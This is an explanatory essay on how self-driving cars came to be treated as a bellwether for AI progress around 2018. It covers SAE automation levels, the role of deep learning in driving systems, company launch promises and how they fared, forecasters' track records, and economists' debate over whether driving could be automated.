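# Why self-driving cars became the public test of AI progress around 2018

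## What did it mean to treat self-driving cars as a test of AI?

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Universities and carmakers have worked on them since the 1980s. In the second half of the 2010s, journalists and some AI researchers also began to treat the cars as a public test of artificial intelligence, reading launches, delays and crashes as news about AI in general.

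In 2018, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was running cars on public roads in Arizona, and Tesla was selling Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relied on the human to intervene. Several companies had announced launch dates between 2018 and 2021. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Eleanor Cummins cited both the launch dates and the death that August in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. She wrote that self-driving cars were "causing scientists to sweat the possibility of another AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest in the field. The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018) had already linked self-driving cars to an AI winter in May, in *AI winter is well on its way*. He thought the optimistic story about AI was starting to break down, most visibly in driving, which he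 called "an actual application of the technology in the real world".

Whether the cars were passing or failing this test depended a good deal on what people meant by "self-driving".

### What counted as self-driving

The industry's usual answer is a six-step scale from SAE International, a standards body for the transport industries. SAE first issued the scale in 2014, and the version current in late 2018 was *J3016_201806 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). Most of the examples below come from the Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*, a plain-text version of SAE's chart.

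| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human; the car only warns or intervenes for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The human, with help on steering or speed | Lane centering |
| 2 | The human, who must supervise constantly while the car handles steering and speed together | Lane centering plus adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | The software, in limited conditions; the human takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
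| 4 | The software, in limited conditions; no human needs to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The software, everywhere and in all conditions | A car that can make any road trip a human driver could |

An SAE level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. The level describes who is meant to be driving, regardless of how well they drive. SAE gives the example of a person who ignores the road while using cruise control but still counts as the driver. Similarly, a car designed for level 4 remains at level 4 when it drives badly or carries a safety driver, an employee who sits ready to take over.

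The limits at level 4, which engineers call the operational design domain, can be tight. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* lists geography, road type and weather among them. *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations*, by Webb, Smith and colleagues at Waymo, classifies the company's system as level 4.

The meaning of "self-driving by 2020" depended on the level of automation. Carmakers were already selling level 2 features in 2018, so at that level the forecast had come true, though a car that needs constant supervision is not strictly self-driving. At level 4, a handful of taxis in one sunny suburb could fulfil it, because the scale sets no minimum service area. At level 5, it meant a car that could go anywhere. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, reported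 an expectation that levels 3 and 4 would reach the market by 2020 and level 5 by 2030. Even 2030 later looked early, as San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote in *Levels of Automation* (2023) that most industry observers thought level 5 was decades away.

Public promises about self-driving cars seldom specified a level of automation, so listeners had to infer one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an example in his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had just predicted that within a year a million Teslas would be on the road with hardware so reliable "that no one needs to pay attention". The journalist Victor Luckerson, whom Brooks quoted, took that to mean level 5. It also matters whether people expected to buy a self-driving car or hail one. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, still tells consumers that no car on sale drives itself, which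 is compatible with driverless taxis operating in a few cities. Two people could agree on the facts about those taxis and still disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

### Which parts of the car used deep learning

The AI being tested was mostly deep learning, the method behind most advances in the field since 2012. Programmers build a neural network from many layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Instead of writing down what a cat looks like, they feed the network photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat", and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each error until the answers improve. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and persistent critic of the method, traced the boom to papers such as one on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. His *Deep Learning*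 (2018) lists ten concerns about what followed. A network does best on material that resembles its training examples, a weakness that matters especially for cars. Popular Science gave the example of a network that can pick out house cats but cannot extend that skill to a prowling lion.

Only part of a 2018 driving system worked this way. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) divides the typical system into two halves. The perception half uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range finder) to work out where the car is, where the lanes run, what is moving nearby and what colour the traffic lights are. The decision-making half picks a route, chooses a manoeuvre, plots a path and turns the wheel.

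Deep learning was most established in perception. Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018) called perception "the most mature area for deep learning" and credited early work with Google's AI researchers for a hundredfold cut in pedestrian-detection errors within months. Decision-making relied much more on hand-written methods, such as searching a graph of possible paths, or listing the states a car can be in and the rules for switching between them. Designers could freely combine the two approaches. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of a deep-learning detector that finds the objects and a classical search algorithm that then plots the path around them.

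Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, is a later but unusually detailed example of the mixture of neural networks and ordinary code. Peng and colleagues found 28 neural networks in it, some feeding their output into others, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). Ordinary code around the networks threw out invalid results and compensated for imperfect ones. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes Apollo's planner as working from 14 predefined scenes, one of them an unprotected right turn at a traffic light. On every cycle, the planner selects the scene that fits, then runs through its stages and tasks.

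It is harder to tell how far Waymo had extended machine learning beyond perception. In May 2018, at Google's developer conference, the company said it used deep networks in "everything from prediction to planning to mapping". In December, Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) described the planner in its cars more cautiously, as a combination of machine learning and "explicit reasoning". The December account is more informative because it included an experiment.

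In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to train a network to drive by imitating people. The network didn't have to interpret raw sensor data. Its input was a clean view from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and its output was a short path for the car to follow. They trained it on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, but in simulation it still got stuck behind parked vehicles or ran into them. Small errors took the car into positions that the human drivers had never been in, and without examples to learn from, the errors grew. The team then added artificial examples in which they knocked the car off its path, sometimes into a collision, and penalised crashes directly during training. After this, the network got past the parked vehicle in simulation, and later drove a minivan around a private test track. Waymo kept its existing planner on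 public roads and called the bar for a fully learned replacement "incredibly high".

Delays to robotaxis were therefore ambiguous evidence about deep learning, because the cause might have been the networks, the hand-written rules around them, or something outside the software. A sceptic could reply that engineers kept the rules because the networks were not yet good enough to drive without them, and ChauffeurNet gives that reply some support, at least for 2018.

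The balance has since shifted, though companies disagree about how far it should. Tesla is betting on an "end-to-end" system, which learns the whole path from camera images to steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's objection that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensors. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, expects the most from systems that combine end-to-end learning with a modular design.

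### From the desert races to Phoenix

The events that made self-driving cars a public test of AI by 2018 began with three races organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2004 it set a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and every car failed within the first few miles. A year later four cars finished a 132-mile course within the time limit, with Stanford University's Stanley in first place. In 2007 the race moved to a mock town, where the cars had to obey California traffic rules while driving among other vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists completed the 60-mile course in time, and Carnegie Mellon University won.

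The races went from no finishers to six in three years, and the later course looked more like real life, so it was easy to expect further rapid progress. But Badue and colleagues, who give these figures, judge the races much simpler than everyday traffic, and according to *Autonomous Driving* (2014) the town course took no account of pedestrians or cyclists. The races also came before the deep-learning boom. Waymo (2019) says the Stanford vehicle used some machine learning to classify terrain, and dates the arrival of deep learning to around 2012 and 2013.

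According to *Autonomous Driving with Deep Learning* (2020), Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, joined Google and built its self-driving group. The project started in secret in 2009. Tesla, Uber and the established carmakers followed during the 2010s. A 2016 New York Times article opened with the words "Autonomous cars have arrived", which Marcus later quoted against the industry in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. By January 2019, Badue and colleagues could name more than twenty companies working on the technology, including Toyota, Ford, Volvo and Baidu.

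On 5 December 2018 Waymo opened a commercial ride service in the Phoenix area. Its cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities, according to a news report carried in Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Launches Nation's First Commercial Self-Driving Taxi in Arizona*. A full robotaxi is a self-driving car that members of the public can hail and pay for, with no human driver aboard. The new service fell short of this because Waymo limited it at first to hundreds of people who had already been riding in its test cars, and kept trained drivers in the vehicles to supervise (Waymo, 2018).

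### What failure would mean

Fear of another "AI winter" lay behind much of the 2018 commentary. The phrase dates from 1984, when the American AI society held a public debate on the subject at its yearly conference, according to an encyclopedia entry reproduced in *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'* (Peters, 2018). The field had already been through one by then. American sponsors funded machine translation research generously from 1954, but in 1966 a government-ordered report found that the machines were slower, more expensive and less accurate than human translators, and the funding ended. Another winter lasted from the late 1980s into the mid-1990s, after desktop computers overtook the specialised workstations on which many had based their hopes for AI.

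The translation episode is a looser precedent than it appears for the worry that disappointing self-driving cars could set back the whole field of AI. According to Popular Science, wider AI research lost much of its DARPA money because Congress decided in 1969 that the agency should fund only work with a direct military use, a rule that also affected other basic science.

Not everyone who used the phrase "AI winter" in 2018 meant a collapse. In the July article that prompted Peters's piece, the technology site The Verge wrote of experts such as Marcus "bracing for a painful recalibration in expectations", which is much milder than laboratories closing. The word can also describe a single industry, as when Oreskovic (2022), in *a long cold winter is here for self driving cars*, applied it to driving alone.

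### Three meanings of "bellwether"

Anyone who predicted an AI winter because self-driving cars were late was treating driving as a bellwether, a field whose progress shows where the rest of AI is heading. That assumption combines three claims that need different evidence.

One meaning is that driving was the public face of AI. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project known as AI100, predicted this in 2016. Its panel wrote that self-driving vehicles would be "most people's first experience with physically embodied AI systems" and would therefore strongly influence what the public thought of AI. This claim is about public attention, so the relevant evidence includes news coverage, opinion surveys and the presence of test cars on city streets. It could be true even if driving were a very unusual task technically.

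Another claim is that driving was a fair test of deep learning. IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* with two of Toyota's self-driving researchers called it "undoubtedly the most ambitious commercial application" of AI, and Piekniewski's remark about a real-world application similarly suggests that the method finally had to work outside the laboratory. Judging this claim requires knowing how much of the car ran on deep learning, whether the failures came from that part, and whether the standard for passing was reasonable. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, spoke of needing "99.9999 percent safety", but a method can fall short of that and still be very useful where mistakes do little harm.

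The boldest claim is that progress in driving predicts progress elsewhere in AI. Brooks opened a post called *AGI Has Been Delayed*, about artificial general intelligence (a system that could do roughly the full range of human mental work), with the news that self-driving cars would be late. He had been sceptical about the cars for more than two years, although he also sat on the AI100 panel that in 2016 expected them to be commonplace soon. Establishing the claim would require comparing the pace of progress in driving with that of other AI work over the same years, most of which were still to come in 2018. Public attention and a fair trial of deep learning would not be enough.

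## What did companies promise, and what came of it?

In the 2010s, company executives set most of the deadlines for self-driving cars. Nissan (2013) set an early one, announcing in August of that year that it would have several models with "Autonomous Drive" ready by 2020. Over the next six years, executives at Daimler, Google, Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Tesla named target dates, all between 2017 and 2025.

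### The dates

Much of the wording in the table below comes directly from the companies. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints Ford's press release in full. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made one forecast in his essay *Lyft Co-Founder*, and Fortune (2016) reported a bolder one. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, announced his aim in a conference talk covered by the BBC's *TED 2015* (2015), and Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated it four months later. The Associated Press reported GM's plan in *GM says it's mass-producing self-driving vehicles without steering wheels, pedals* (2018).

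Musk's earlier claims are less well documented. They come from the Luckerson article that Brooks quoted in 2019, so some of the phrasing may be Luckerson's. The Daimler forecast and the figure of a million robotaxis come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020). Ford named its SAE level, but the other levels are inferences from what each speaker said the car would do.

| Who and when | Claim | SAE level | Deadline | Outcome | Source for the claim |
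|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | Unclear, 2 to 4 | 2020 | Nissan lowered the level in 2014 | Nissan |
| Daimler's chairman, 2014 | Fully self-driving vehicles could be ready | 4 or 5 | 2025 | Missed | Brooks |
| Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son, then 11, would not have to take a driving test | 4 or 5 | Late 2019 | Missed, except for a small service near Phoenix | BBC |
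| Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Teslas would have "complete autonomy" | 4 or 5 | 2017, with regulators' approval in 2018 | Missed | Brooks |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume" car in a commercial ride service | 4 | 2021 | Missed | Electrek |
| Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides | 4 | 2021 | Missed | Zimmer |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities | 4, on a huge scale | 2025 | Missed | Fortune |
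| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | At least 4, for one trip | 2017 | Had not happened by May 2019 | Brooks |
| Musk, 2017 | People could safely sleep in their Teslas | 4 or 5 | About 2019 | Missed | Brooks |
| GM, January 2018 | Cars with no steering wheel, pedals or backup driver would carry passengers | 4 | 2019 | Missed | Associated Press |
| Musk, April 2019 | "one million robo-taxis" | 5, as Luckerson read it | 2020 | None | Brooks |

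Nissan has the best claim to have kept its promise, because the promise was so loose. The company met its 2020 date by lowering the level of automation. In its announcement it had promised "less input from the driver", which a level 2 car could deliver, but in the next sentence it offered "true independence and mobility" to old and disabled people, some of whom would need a car that drove itself. Nissan soon settled on the smaller promise. In July 2014 its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, made clear that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?* reported.

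Ford made a much more specific promise. It said it would produce self-driving cars without steering wheels or pedals in high volumes within five years, first for ride services and later for sale to consumers, according to Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*. At the time, Ford was still building up its test fleet to about 30 cars. It had also stopped trying to reach full automation by gradually improving driver assistance, because its chief technical officer considered the handover between software and human too problematic.

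Google had made much the same choice in 2013. In its early tests, employees switched on the software on a motorway and monitored it until their exit, Urmson told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2016, but the company then decided that the car must do all the driving. The decision was defensible on safety grounds, but it left Google with no partly automated system to sell while its fully self-driving car was late.

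*GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* (Korosec, 2018) reported that GM planned to start a taxi service by 2019 and had asked the US government for permission to run Chevrolet Bolts without manual controls. GM could partly blame the regulator for the delay that followed. According to the law firm Foley, NHTSA did not publish the petition until 19 March 2019, about fourteen months after GM announced it. But the petition concerned the missing controls, and GM's self-driving unit, Cruise, was not ready to run its cars without supervision anyway. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) pointed out that Cruise's "fully driverless" tests in San Francisco in December 2020 still had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Cruise later opened a regular service there, but GM suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom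 another vehicle had hit, and disbanded the unit in December 2024.

Urmson first mentioned his son to explain his motive. In October 2015, someone asked him how soon people might be able to buy a self-driving car, and he answered by mentioning the boy again, which turned the remark into a launch date. Fortune (2015) described this as a four-year horizon. By 2019 he was running a start-up, Aurora, and Luckerson quoted him as expecting self-driving cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". Compared with his 2015 remark, this looks like a sharp loss of confidence, and Brooks presented it as a reality check.

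A reader who commented on Brooks's post supplied a fuller quotation from an April 2019 interview, in which Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and the decades referred to the phase-in afterwards. Brooks replied that those early deployments would fall short of level 5, which was fair, though Urmson had not claimed otherwise. The small-scale forecast was correct. Urmson also spoke that spring of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, which was far too high. Waymo had 1,500 cars in service in May 2025, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

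Waymo's vehicle orders showed its optimism. In 2018 the company announced agreements for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. These were maximums, so Waymo broke no promise by buying fewer. But it would hardly have negotiated for up to 82,000 cars if it had expected to need only 1,500 seven years later. By May 2025 it had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and was building 2,000 more of the Jaguars with the supplier Magna.

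### What companies gained from an early date

An early target date could help a company attract engineers and partners years before anyone could check it. Ford announced its 2021 target together with a $75 million investment in Velodyne, a maker of lidar sensors, the purchase of an Israeli machine-learning company, and a plan to double its Palo Alto staff by the end of 2017. Sage and Lienert (2016) noted in *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* that rivals had already made inroads, although Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, insisted that "We're not in a race to be first". Ford needed engineers and start-ups that could also work with Google or Tesla, and a carmaker that expected no self-driving car before 2030 would probably have found it harder to hire.

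Lyft was looking for partners to bring self-driving cars to its network. In a set of company slides, Castor offered developers access to millions of rides, data from real journeys and a dispatch system that would send their cars only on routes they could handle. The same slides repeat the promise that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Lyft expected the change much sooner than carmakers did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*, carmakers expected consumers to start buying self-driving cars in large numbers by about 2025. Zimmer thought city dwellers would have mostly stopped owning cars by then.

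Share prices may have mattered too, particularly at Tesla. Brooks thinks that Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis helped the company's stock, and that two more forecasts in 2020 did the same. In July Musk predicted level 5 within the year, and in December he predicted full autonomy in 2021. This is Brooks's interpretation, and he doesn't analyze price movements to support it. If he is right, it would explain why missing one date did so little to discourage further predictions.

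Tesla also let customers pay for self-driving software when they bought a car, on the understanding that it would enable the software later. According to Brooks, many paid because they hoped to use their own cars as taxis. In 2024 Musk announced that the taxi service would instead use a purpose-built vehicle, the Cybercab. Brooks admitted that the hype had misled him too. He had once expected privately driven cars to double as taxis, but he now doubts that this will happen before 2050.

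The executives could have made these promises honestly. Urmson told the senators that companies were "placing bets on self-driving cars", and it can be sensible to fund a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. Uber made such a bet, on a technology that was once supposed to make the company profitable, and lost. In December 2020 it gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash. A launch date leaves out the odds of success. A one-in-four chance of launching by 2021 might justify the same investment, but a company would probably not announce those odds in a press release.

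### The retreats

Most of the carmakers' retreats came in 2019 or later. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, who had succeeded Fields at Ford, told an audience in Detroit that Ford had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. He kept the 2021 date but said the first uses would be narrow because the problem was so complex. In November Daimler's chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check". Making the cars safe had been harder than the company expected, and it now doubted how much they would earn.

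Musk kept making promises. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October he said the fleet would reach 500 that year, and in November he said it would double, which would bring it to about 60.

In Brooks's account, companies also retreated more quietly, by letting the meaning of "self-driving car" change from a family car that needed no driver to a taxi service. He is partly right, especially about Tesla. His account fits the other promises less well, because Ford, Lyft and GM were all talking about ride services from the start. They were wrong about when those services would arrive and how big they would be.

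### Was everyone over-optimistic?

The table lists people who named early dates, so it doesn't show what anyone else believed. Even car executives had only recently become optimistic. In October 2015 Fortune reported that most of them thought a commercial self-driving car was "a decade or more away", and treated Google as the exception. Ten months later Electrek described Ford's 2021 target as in line with most of the industry. Part of the shift may have come from a change of product, since a taxi fleet in a few mapped districts is easier to deliver than a car for sale. But the forecasts moved four or five years earlier in only ten months, and competition between the companies seems at least as likely a cause as progress in the software.

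Brooks disagreed in public. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. The newspaper columnist Michael Hiltzik describes him as a man on a mission to deflate hyperbole, but "nothing like a Luddite". Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed MIT's AI laboratory. His argument was mostly about deployment. In 1987 a team in Munich led by Ernst Dickmanns had run a van for 20 kilometres on a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. Brooks thought researchers had spent the next thirty years working on the driving and very little on picking people up, dropping them off or making money. He therefore made predictions about viable businesses and ignored demonstrations.

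Most of his predictions about cars took the form "no earlier than". These four concern taxis:

| Brooks's prediction, January 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Waymo opened a service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020; Brooks did not count it |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025 and five by the end |
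| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks scored this as correct in July 2026, ahead of time |
| A driverless taxi in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | By the end of 2024 Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions about cars, robots and space travel had "held up pretty well" overall and had been a little too optimistic. The "no earlier than" format helped him, because such a forecast is right if the event happens late or never happens. A forecaster could get a perfect score just by choosing dates far enough away. Brooks was more careful than that, and his dates for ten and fifty cities look good. His San Francisco forecast looks worse. He concedes that Waymo's service there "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years before his date, but he has declined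 to mark himself wrong because the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they will stop, and because people help them remotely.

It is debatable how much remote help should count against a robotaxi, and Brooks's own answer has changed. In May 2019, he responded to Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by setting three conditions. The car must have no human safety driver, carry paying members of the public to destinations they choose, and run on regular streets among ordinary human-driven cars. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat any Tesla robotaxis that were working by the end of 2020. Brooks predicted that no Tesla taxis would meet his conditions on 31 December 2020, and none did.

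The conditions were meant to stop companies from redefining what counts as a taxi, and they are still a good test. Waymo's original service of December 2018 fails them because it still had drivers in the cars. The Chandler service of October 2020 seems to meet them as written, since anyone in the area could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to count it because Waymo still had remote overseers and would not say whether each of them watched more than one car, which in effect added a fourth condition. He also thought the service was tiny, as Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of the year.

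His worry about remote staff was reasonable. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human, and that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Each car drove itself for nearly all of the journey, but the fleet still needed people on call. Staffing also determines whether a robotaxi is cheaper to run than a taxi, which was the commercial reason for removing the driver.

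In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (July 2026) relaxed his rule to accept services with remote helpers, but still excluded any with a safety driver in the front seats. He concluded that fifty cities before 2028 remained out of reach. That conclusion is sound, because Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten during 2026 and would then have to reach fifty in a single year. But if the relaxed rule also applied to San Francisco, the only remaining objection would be about where the cars stop. Without that objection, his forecast for the city would have been eight years too pessimistic.

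He has also tracked executives' forecasts, using a collection he captured in March 2017. By January 2021, twelve of the twenty-one had passed their dates without coming true. By January 2026, when he counted twenty, eighteen were due and he judged that none had been met, even late. His judgment is severe partly because he takes a strict view of remote help, but the forecasts of private cars that drive themselves everywhere failed even on a generous reading. The collection is good evidence of what executives said in public, but not of what their engineers thought.

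### What people expected when they had to give odds

In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because he kept meeting people who disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% that April and had lowered it to below 50% by 2018. He lost. The first city that might have qualified was Phoenix, in 2022.

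Christiano reasoned in 2016 that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from a technology's current limitations. In 2023, he thought that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate given the same information, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field.

By his account, most of the experts and technologists he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars found it absurd. He therefore rejects the idea that everyone was wildly optimistic. He attributes that impression to vague headlines, Musk, and high company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

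This evidence is thin because it rests on one man's memory of conversations seven years earlier, only three of them with insiders, and someone who goes looking for bets will mostly find people who disagree with him. Its one advantage over a press release is that the people who took the bets stood to lose money if they were wrong. Christiano's next estimate also shows how hard the timing was to predict, even for someone who had just been corrected. In July 2023 he gave a median of about two and a half years for public service in ten of the fifty largest US cities, which points to the beginning of 2026, when Waymo was in five of them.

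The worst predictions generally came from executives with something to sell, staff to hire or investors to please, and from the newspapers that put the executives' dates in headlines. Specialists were more cautious, with exceptions. Urmson, who set one of the earliest deadlines, had been a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon before he joined Google. The AI100 panel, which had no cars to sell, was also optimistic.

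What the delay can show about AI depends heavily on whose forecast one starts from. Someone who believed Ford in 2016 had a lot to explain by the end of 2021, and might reasonably have wondered whether something was wrong with the underlying technology. The missed deadline was mild evidence at most for someone who had given Christiano's ten cities a 30% chance, because that person already thought failure more than twice as likely as success.

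## Why driving and not some other task?

People judged AI by self-driving cars, rather than by researchers' work on translation, speech or board games, partly because economists had been citing driving since the early 2000s as an example of work that computers would struggle to do. The carmakers' promises came later, and they explain why people expected the cars soon but not why people judged AI by them.

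### The economists' left turn

Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard wanted to work out which jobs computers would change. They reasoned that a computer can replace a person at a task if people can supply the information in a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. Some rules are logical steps, as when an airport kiosk checks a credit card against a reservation. Others are statistical, like the equation that the American mortgage company Fannie Mae fitted to past loans to estimate whether a new borrower would default.

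Driving seemed to fail both conditions. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, Levy and Murnane (2005) described a truck driver turning left against traffic, who has to combine what he sees and hears from the street with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel. Even if engineers could capture all this information, they thought it unlikely that anyone could work out the rules he was following. They compared the problem to telling a child how to ride a bicycle, since the child will still fall a few times while learning.

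In their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of a task that would be hard to automate. That year, no car finished DARPA's first desert race, which seemed to support their view. In October 2010, Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person at the wheel. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against the Machine*, contrasted Levy and Murnane's example with Google's car and concluded that the challenge of driving in traffic "has largely been met". In their view, the car showed how quickly computers were improving at pattern recognition in general.

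They exaggerated the contrast. They said the book had claimed that driving could not be automated, but the passage they quoted, reprinted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), describes such work as enormously difficult "at present". Google's figures were also weak evidence that anyone had largely met the challenge, since the cars had driven about 140 miles with some human help for every mile without it.

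Levy and Murnane returned to the subject in *Dancing with Robots* (2013), arguing that Google had made the job easier. Its car relied on hand-edited maps of the few roads where Google was testing it, and on a human for emergencies. If a softball rolls into the street, they wrote, a collision-avoidance system detects a small, harmless object, while an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had instead cited Google's map data as proof that its engineers had taken no shortcuts.

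The two sides mostly agreed about how the car worked but disagreed about what it showed. Levy and Murnane themselves pointed out that simplifying a task is a normal way to computerise it. Amazon, for example, gives its customers a form to fill in because software is bad at reading chatty emails. A car that needs a detailed map could still put a taxi driver out of work, but it would be weaker evidence that computers had acquired a human driver's flexibility, which is what matters to anyone using cars to judge AI.

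Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford sided with Brynjolfsson and McAfee. Their paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) quoted the left-turn passage and predicted that truck driving would soon be automated. They thought large amounts of data could turn a vague problem into a well-defined one. For example, a car could carry a three-dimensional map of the whole road network and handle snow by comparing the scene with records from the last snowfall.

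The argument also appeared outside economics. In a blog post, *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, John Naughton recalled that ten years earlier he would confidently have said that city driving was beyond computers. He didn't expect to see the cars on the road any time soon, but he treated them as evidence about computers in general, and thought they showed "an urgent need to revise our assumptions" about machines.

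Part of the example's appeal was that Levy and Murnane had committed themselves in print years before Google's announcement, so nobody could accuse Google's admirers of picking an easy task afterwards. But driving was only one of the economists' examples. Levy and Murnane had ranked writing a legal brief as equally hard to program, and in 2003 they and their colleague David Autor had mentioned city driving together with reading the handwriting on a cheque. By 2013 Frey and Osborne thought computers could do much of both other tasks, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee had centred their story on the car. A working car on a public road was a better illustration than a program that reads cheques.

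### From recognising images to steering

Nobody can say exactly what a driver does, but a deep learning network might still learn it from examples, as networks had learned to recognise objects in photographs. The view through a windscreen is also an image, so after the 2012 successes in image recognition it was natural to think that networks might learn to steer next.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a network to turn images from a single front-facing camera directly into steering commands. They wanted to avoid picking out features such as lane markings by hand and writing "if, then, else" rules about them, which was roughly the work Levy and Murnane had thought hopeless.

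ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon in 1989, had already steered a car on public roads. In the early 2000s a DARPA project called DAVE used the same approach to drive a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley, but it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. NVIDIA had far more data and computing power. It also had a better kind of network than ALVINN's, a convolutional one, which scans small filters across the whole image and so can detect the same feature wherever it appears.

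By late March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. The car logged the driver's steering along with the video, so every image was paired with what the driver did at that moment. The team kept only the footage in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra curves so that the network would not be biased toward driving straight. Training then adjusted about 250,000 numbers inside the network to reduce the average squared difference between its steering and the human's.

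Like Waymo with ChauffeurNet two years later, NVIDIA had to add examples of recovering from mistakes. It mounted two more cameras, one on each side of the central one. Their pictures looked as if the car had drifted left or right, and the team paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The team used software to simulate further shifts and rotations.

The team tested the network first in a simulator, on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded driving. The simulator altered each frame to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the team counted one intervention and charged six seconds for it, the time they thought a person would need to take over, straighten the car and hand back control. They then calculated the percentage of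 the time that the network could drive:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

Ten interventions in ten minutes therefore give a score of 90%. On real roads, the team measured the share of time that the car steered itself, which was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway with no interventions.

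Under the simulator's formula, a score of 98% would still mean that a person had to step in every five minutes. The road figure also excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, so the network never had to attempt Levy and Murnane's left turn. Its only output was steering. A reply under NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* confirms that each decision used only the current frame, and a single frame cannot show how fast an oncoming truck is approaching.

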